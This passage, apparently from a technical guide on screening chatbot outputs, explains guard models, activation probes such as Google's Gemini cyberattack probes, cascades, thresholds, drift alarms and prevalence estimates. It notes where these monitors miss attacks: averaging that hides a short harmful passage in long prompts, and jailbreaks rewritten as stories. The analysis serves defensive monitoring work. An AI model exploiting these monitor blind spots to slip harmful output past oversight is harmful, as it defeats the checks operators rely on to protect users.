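A new policy doesn't change the classifier's output. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 chatbot outputs are unsafe and the classifier catches 80 of them. The company then decides that personal medical advice is also unsafe, which makes 50 more of the outputs unsafe. The classifier flags these no more often than safe text, so it catches perhaps one. Its miss rate rises from 20% to about 46%, but the embeddings, the scores and the number of flags stay the same, so no monitor can detect the rise without new labels.

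Retraining a guard model for a new policy is harder than refitting a logistic regression. Sandoval and Topcu's *Regime-Conditional Verification* therefore leaves the guard model unchanged and fits two logistic regressions on its hidden state to estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. One checks texts that the guard model called safe for misses, and the other checks texts that it called unsafe for false alarms. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the method reverses the verdict.

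In all 60 paired comparisons, two regressions worked better than a single one for all texts. The estimated probabilities that a verdict is wrong (not that a text is unsafe) were also well calibrated, with an ECE between 1.1% and 1.4% on held-out texts from the same data sets. The table shows how the corrections affected agreement with the judge, GPT-5-Nano, which applied the operator's policy.

| Data set and guard model | Agreement with the judge | Missed unsafe texts recovered | False-alarm rate |
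|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

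Agreement rose in every row, but so did three of the six false-alarm rates. Agreement rose most for Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the same correction would probably lower it on ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the corrected system would flag about 690 more safe outputs and catch at most 81 more unsafe ones. An operator would have to recalibrate the estimates on live traffic before reversing verdicts.

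The study's nearest test of a policy change is a rule that treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver were not trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of it than of the rules they were trained on. Correction reduced the gap to at most 1.8 points. It also helped on WildGuardMix, though the remaining gap was larger. Correction did not help WildGuard, which had been trained on the rule.

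This result is useful, but the regressions had to learn the rule from labels that already applied it. For each data set, Sandoval and Topcu used 80% of the texts for training and calibration, or about 13,100 judge labels for PKU-SafeRLHF and 9,400 for WildGuardMix. They tested only one added rule, and the method requires the guard model's hidden states. An operator who already uses a logistic regression on embeddings has less reason to add this layer, because refitting that classifier takes the same kind of labels and very little computing.

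### Noticing new texts without labels

The same estimates can be used to raise an alarm. If the regressions are calibrated to current traffic, the average estimated probability of a mistake equals the guard model's error rate, so the operator can track that rate without labeling any text. But new kinds of text can break the calibration, so the average may be wrong when the operator needs it. Sandoval and Topcu therefore count how many estimates cross certain limits and raise an alarm if the count stays above its usual level.

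They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by adding texts from a category of harm that the regressions had not seen. The category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 texts. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 texts from the new category had arrived. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs without a new category. A standard statistical test on the distribution of scores detected the new category in all 100 runs, slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the same 90 runs. The standard test is simpler and probably the better choice for most operators.

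Neither result shows that an alarm would detect rare harm. The median share at the first alarm was at least 6% for every category, so a new type of unsafe answer that makes up 0.1% of the output might never set one off. Alarms can also become less sensitive over time. The researchers tested this by adding several categories one after another, counting each as normal traffic once they had dealt with it. In two of five sequences, the last category raised no alarm.

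After an alarm, they had the judge label 300 texts, refitted the regressions, and checked the result on another 300, with up to four rounds of labelling. In 79 of the 100 simulated episodes described earlier, this produced a version within five percentage points of the former performance. That version caught more unsafe texts than the one it replaced in only 44 of those 79 episodes, the same number in 27, and fewer in 8. Many of the 79 therefore came that close because the new texts had done little damage, not because the new labels had fixed it.

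### Checks after a change

The most useful check is a fixed set of labelled texts that the operator never trains on and rescores at every change. It should include ordinary safe traffic, borderline safe texts, and unsafe texts from every category in the policy. The operator should store the texts themselves, since a new network can't use old embeddings.

Scoring the same texts before and after a change makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 500 unsafe texts and the new one misses 130. The new version misses 40 that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed, so 50 verdicts have changed. If the two versions were equally good, those 50 should split about 25 each way, give or take 7. A split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely to be chance. The same miss rates on two separate sets of 500 unsafe texts would be much weaker evidence.

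After replacing the embedding network, the operator should refit the weights, the threshold and any calibration before comparing the versions. It can keep the old version in service until the new one passes, and run both on live traffic for a while to see where they disagree. It should also watch the share of texts flagged. A classifier that normally flags 1% of live traffic would probably flag far more if its scores became random, even if its average confidence looked normal. This share can miss the failure on a balanced test set like the one Sahoo and colleagues used, where a broken classifier can flag about half of the texts, just as a good one does.

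A fixed set can't show how the classifier handles texts written after the operator built the set. To find out, people have to label fresh samples from live traffic, including texts that the classifier passed with confidence, because Majhi and colleagues found most of the missed attacks among such texts. Before launch, the operator can prepare for new texts by splitting the data by source, as described earlier, and by category of harm.

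If the policy changes, the fixed set needs new labels before anyone uses it again. Otherwise, a classifier that still follows the old policy gets a perfect score. A judge can do most of the relabelling, but people should check the texts that the new rule affects and any that look like attacks. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial changes to a chatbot's answers could make some judges label every harmful answer as safe. A classifier refitted on such labels would learn to pass harmful answers altered in the same way.

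## How should scores be used to screen large volumes of output?

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs and 1,000 of them are unsafe, a base rate of 0.1%. A small classifier with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2% catches 800 of the unsafe outputs. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 safe ones. Of the 20,780 flags, 3.8% are correct, so reviewers would read about 26 flagged outputs to find one that is unsafe.

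The operator can run a guard model on only those 20,780 outputs. If the guard model misses 10% of unsafe texts and flags 5% of safe ones, it flags 720 of the 800 unsafe outputs and 999 of the 19,980 safe ones. The cascade then flags 1,719 outputs in total, 42% of which are unsafe. It misses 280 unsafe outputs, because the classifier passed 200 and the guard model cleared 80.

The last column of the table adds up the errors, counting one miss as 50 false alarms.

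| Screening | Flags | Unsafe outputs missed | Precision | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | undefined | 50,000 |
| Small classifier alone | 20,780 | 200 | 3.8% | 29,980 |
| Guard model alone | 50,850 | 100 | 1.8% | 54,950 |
| Cascade | 1,719 | 280 | 41.9% | 14,999 |

The guard model misses the fewest unsafe outputs, but it is worse overall than no screening because it falsely flags 5% of the 999,000 safe outputs, or nearly 50,000. Adding it as a second stage after the classifier removes 18,981 of the classifier's false alarms but adds 80 misses. This is worthwhile unless one miss is worse than about 237 false alarms.

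A cascade also saves money. At the price Waibl and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 as a judge, checking all the outputs would cost $950, and checking only the flagged ones would cost about $20.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two models' errors are independent among safe texts and among unsafe texts. The guard model then flags 5% of the safe texts that the classifier flagged, the same rate as for all safe texts. In practice, both models may well flag the same harmless chemistry lesson. If the guard model flags 30% of the safe texts it receives, the cascade raises 5,994 false alarms instead of 999, and precision falls from 42% to 11%.

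Shared misses have the opposite effect. The guard model would miss 100 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs if it screened them all. The cascade misses only 200 if the classifier has already missed those same 100, but 300 if the classifier caught them all.

The operator should therefore measure the guard model's false-alarm rate on texts that the classifier has flagged. Choosing two models that work differently also helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared how an activation probe and two separate classifiers ranked a set of attempted attacks. The two separate classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to a separate classifier's, although all three learned from much the same data.

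### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let p be the probability that a text is unsafe, and count the cost of a false alarm as 1 and the cost of a miss as m. Flagging the text has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the text is safe. Passing it has an expected cost of p × m. Flagging is cheaper if

p × m > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + m)

With m = 50, the operator should flag every text with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. Most texts just above that threshold are safe. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule and compares it to refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

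The formula changes slightly if a flag sends the text to a reviewer instead of blocking it. A review takes the same time whether or not the text is unsafe, so the operator compares 1 with p × m and the threshold is 1/50. The difference hardly matters here, but it grows as m gets smaller. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, counts a miss as five false alarms and sets the threshold at 1/5, although Elkan's formula gives 1/6 because the example assigns no penalty to correct decisions.

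The rule applies to each text, whereas a classifier's precision is an average over all the texts it flags. In the million-output case, 3.8% of flags are correct, which is above 2%, but the lowest-scoring flagged texts could still have a risk well below 2%. If so, a higher threshold would reduce the cost.

### Which decisions need calibrated scores?

The 2% rule works only if a score of 0.02 means a 2% risk. Suppose that class weights have left the classifier's scores calibrated for traffic that is half unsafe, but the true base rate is 0.1%. By the base-rate correction described earlier, a text with a risk of 1/51, or about 2%, would then score 0.95. An operator who flagged everything above 0.02 would flag texts with a risk as low as about 1 in 49,000.

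If the scores rank texts well but are not calibrated, the operator can compute the total loss from errors on labelled texts at each possible threshold and choose the one with the lowest loss. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier whose scores are usually too extreme but tend to be in the right order. The labelled texts must have the same base rate as live traffic, or the operator must weight them to match it.

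Choosing the least certain texts for review requires only ranking them by certainty. If four texts have logits of 3, 1, −0.5 and −4, the two least certain are those with logits of 1 and −0.5, which are closest to zero. Dividing every logit by 2 changes all four probabilities but selects the same two texts. A correction that adds a constant to every logit, however, can change which texts are closest to zero. Hu found that reviewing the least confident verdicts lowered the error rate among the rest for every model.

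Human review is most useful on the texts where it reduces expected loss the most, and these are not always the least certain ones. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. The better decision for a text with a 50% risk is to flag it, which has an expected loss of 0.5 false alarms. For a text with a 2% risk, flagging it and letting it through both have an expected loss of about 1. A reviewer who is always right therefore prevents about twice as much loss by checking the second text. Choosing texts this way again requires calibrated probabilities.

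### Learning when to ask a person

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to decide which of an LLM's moderation verdicts a person should check. The LLM answers with a single number that stands for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the policy doesn't settle this". The small model, a ridge regression, uses the token probabilities, the LLM's stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive answers to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. If that probability is below a threshold, the verdict goes to a reviewer. Cases without enough evidence can go to senior reviewers, and cases the policy doesn't settle can go to the people who write it.

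On a public set of English texts, the small model predicted errors better than the usual measures of confidence did. When predicting GPT-4o mini's errors, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single measure. Results on a set of short videos were mixed. For GPT-4.1 mini, the small model was worse than the best single measure at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with a macro-F1 of 69% compared with 72%.

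The published savings are harder to accept. The researchers report that their method cut the cost of screening the texts with GPT-4o mini from $132 to $38. But in their set-up each error costs about $0.85 and each review about $0.54 (0.64 times as much), so the method's 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Their published formula double-counts the saving from each error that a reviewer catches. It leaves the error out of the count of remaining errors, then subtracts its cost as well. The table's last column instead adds the cost of the reviews to the cost of the remaining errors, as inferred from the published F1 scores.

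| Rule for GPT-4o mini | Reviews | Errors left | Published cost | Reviews plus remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Review if the top two answers have similar probabilities | 331 | 33 | $132 | about $207 |
| Learned rule | 148 | 45 | $38 | about $118 |

The learned rule is still much better than the simple one, but it saves little compared with trusting every verdict. With these costs, a review is worthwhile only if the LLM is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and at that point reversing a yes-or-no verdict would be cheaper than asking a person. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on lost business. But if a missed output can do serious harm, a review may cost only a fiftieth as much as an error, and in that case a verdict is worth checking once it has a 2% chance of being wrong.

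### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the fullest published account of a cascade that starts with activation probes. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They tested only prompts and this one type of misuse, so the error rates do not apply to chatbot answers.

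All their probes read one layer halfway through the model. The main designs differ in how they combine the tokens:

- The mean linear probe computes a weighted sum of each token's activations and averages the results over the whole prompt.
- The running-average probe uses the same weights, but keeps a running average and takes its highest value.
- The attention probe passes each token through a small neural network and computes several weighted averages, with weights that it learns to put on the most informative tokens.
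- MultiMax replaces those weighted averages with the highest value that any token reaches.
- The rolling-window attention probe computes attention-weighted averages over every stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a variant of MultiMax.

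The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attacks chosen and labelled by security experts. They deliberately made the test data different from the training data. It included long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a request placed before, after or between whole code repositories. Other tests used conversations that turn malicious over several messages, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The researchers also used harmless questions about security to test for false alarms.

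For each design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also used the validation data to choose each probe's threshold. The table shows the results for the main designs and for two Gemini models that received a written prompt and returned a label.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
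|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
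| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

The probe designs differ most on long prompts. As with long chatbot answers, averaging the scores hides a short harmful passage, and taking the maximum causes more false alarms. The mean linear probe missed nearly every long attack, while one MultiMax probe missed none but flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. The rolling window is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum.

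An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.4%, but was 22 times as expensive to train. On public classification tasks without such a shift between training and test data, logistic regression did nearly as well as the best designs, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.95 against 0.98.

### How certain are the Gemini results?

The weighted error gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to misses, and 2 to false alarms on security questions. The published totals match if errors are averaged within each of these three groups before weighting. Under that calculation, a rule that never flags anything would have a weighted error of 8.8%, so the running-average probe's 8.6% is barely better than no screening.

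These weights apply to error rates, so they reflect both how bad each error is and how common each kind of prompt is. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) explain that the best classifier depends only on the ratio, between the two classes, of base rate times error severity. Weights of 50 and 5 imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, but only about 10 times as bad if one in 100 is.

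The choice of error weights affects which classifier performs best. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the LLMs, but in the main results Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than every probe. The best probes did outperform the LLMs under an earlier weighting that counted misses a fifth as much.

The probes' error bars show how much the result might change with another 100 random starting points, while the LLMs' error bars show the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. Neither range includes the other source of uncertainty. The published percentages suggest there were only about 231 long attacks, so the rolling-window probe's miss rate of 3.0% could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%. When the researchers resampled their training runs, that probe clearly beat the older designs but beat AlphaEvolve's probe only 51% of the time.

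### Deferring the uncertain cases

The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The software accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to an LLM. To choose the thresholds, the researchers first suppose that every prompt goes to the LLM, then reassign prompts to the probe, starting from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they take prompts from whichever end adds less error per LLM call avoided.

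A cascade can be more accurate than the LLM alone, because the probe is right about some prompts that the LLM gets wrong. Kramár and colleagues report that deferring about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring only about 2% of cases.

The gain is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the researchers drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade. An appendix also lists the deferred share at the 8% setting as about 3%. In live traffic, the share would depend on how many prompts score between the thresholds, and the test set contains far more attacks than ordinary use does.

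Anthropic's cascade for chatbot answers has only one threshold at the first stage, so anything below it passes. In the first version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier a third the size of the second checked everything and escalated about 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cost because it ran on all traffic. Replacing it with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, and escalating about 5.5% of traffic cut the system's running cost to about an eighth.

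After escalating a query, the later version still uses the probe's score. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 0.65. In a month of live traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or fewer than one in 100 of those it escalated.

Both designs depend on the first stage being unsure when it is wrong. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, found that deferring by confidence often works well, but that other rules can do much better if the labels are noisy, the data has shifted, or the second model is good at only some inputs. GuardChain's failure on new attacks, described earlier, is an example of shifted data. An operator can reduce the risk by also sending a random sample of confident cases to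 the second stage.

### Estimating how much output is unsafe

The share of outputs that a classifier flags, f, is not the share that is unsafe, π. The operator can get from one to the other with the same conversion as for scores calibrated to a judge. Applied to a whole population, it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives for medical tests:

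π = (f − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

If the classifier flags 3% of outputs, with a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%, the estimated share of unsafe outputs is 0.01 / 0.78, or 1.3%. The table shows how this estimate changes with the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Estimated share unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 0.6% |
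| 3.0% | 0% |

The miss rate affects the estimate much less than the false-alarm rate does. Changing it from 20% to 10% or 30% moves the estimate only to 1.1% or 1.5%. The operator should therefore put most of its labelling effort into measuring the false-alarm rate. If 40 of 2,000 safe texts set off the classifier, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 2.6%, which would put the estimate anywhere from about 2.0% down to 0.5%. If the same share of 50,000 safe texts set it off, the estimate would range only from about 1.4% down to 1.1%.

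Estimating the harm rate from flags is harder when harm is rare. In the million-output case, the small classifier flags 2.078% of outputs, and the formula correctly gives a harm rate of 0.1%. If the operator believes the false-alarm rate is 1.9% when it is actually 2%, the estimate more than doubles to 0.23%. If the operator believes it is 2.1%, the estimate is negative. The cascade's flags are a better basis for the estimate because its false-alarm rate is only 0.1%. Overstating that rate by a tenth lowers the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

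*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers and sets negative estimates to zero. To get an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates, the software redraws both the data and the measured error rates 10,000 times and applies the formula each time.

A classifier that catches very little can make the formula useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in customer-service-style transactions and flagged nothing in one batch. The zero flags gave almost no information about how many defects there were, because no correction can recover the true share from them.

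The operator must also measure the labeller's error rates on texts like those in live traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction is wrong if the labeller makes more mistakes on high-risk content and the error rates come from a convenience sample with a different share of that content.

Another method, PPI++, does not require the classifier's false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that it starts with the unsafe share of a random sample labelled by people, then adds a fraction of the difference between the flagged share of all traffic and that of the sample. Suppose people find 1.2% of the sample unsafe, and the classifier flags 2.8% of the sample but 3.0% of all traffic. If the fraction is 0.3, the estimate is 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.26%. PPI++ uses the fraction that makes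 the estimate least variable. The sample must contain enough unsafe texts, which makes labelling expensive when they are rare.

### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged outputs cannot reveal what the classifier missed, so people also have to read a random sample of the outputs it passed. If 0.1% of the passed outputs were unsafe, the chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 3,000 therefore shows only that the unsafe rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. In general, when a sample contains no unsafe outputs, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of outputs read.

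In the million-output case, the small classifier passes 979,220 outputs. If 0.1% of those were harmful, it would miss 979 and catch 800, so its miss rate could be as high as 55%. It actually misses 200, or 0.02% of the outputs it passes, and an audit of 3,000 passed outputs would have a 54% chance of finding none of them.

The operator can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling each group of outputs separately.

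| Group | Outputs | Unsafe | Unsafe outputs expected in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the small classifier | 979,220 | 200 | 0.6 |
| Flagged by the classifier, cleared by the guard model | 19,061 | 80 | 12.6 |

To estimate the total number of unsafe outputs, the operator weights each one found by the number of outputs it represents. If the operator reads 3,000 outputs from each group, each unsafe output found represents about 326 outputs in the first group and about 6 in the second. The second group therefore gives a usable estimate of the guard model's misses, but finding a single unsafe output by chance in the first group would change the total by hundreds.

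A judge can reduce the number of passed outputs that people need to read. Suppose a judge with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks 100,000 of these outputs, which would cost about $95 with GPT-5.2. About 20 of them are unsafe. The judge flags about 18 of those and 1,000 safe ones, so people read about 1,018 outputs instead of 100,000. However, if the same judge labelled the classifier's training data, it may miss the same texts that the classifier learned to pass. The operator then needs a different judge and a smaller random sample that people read without help from a model.
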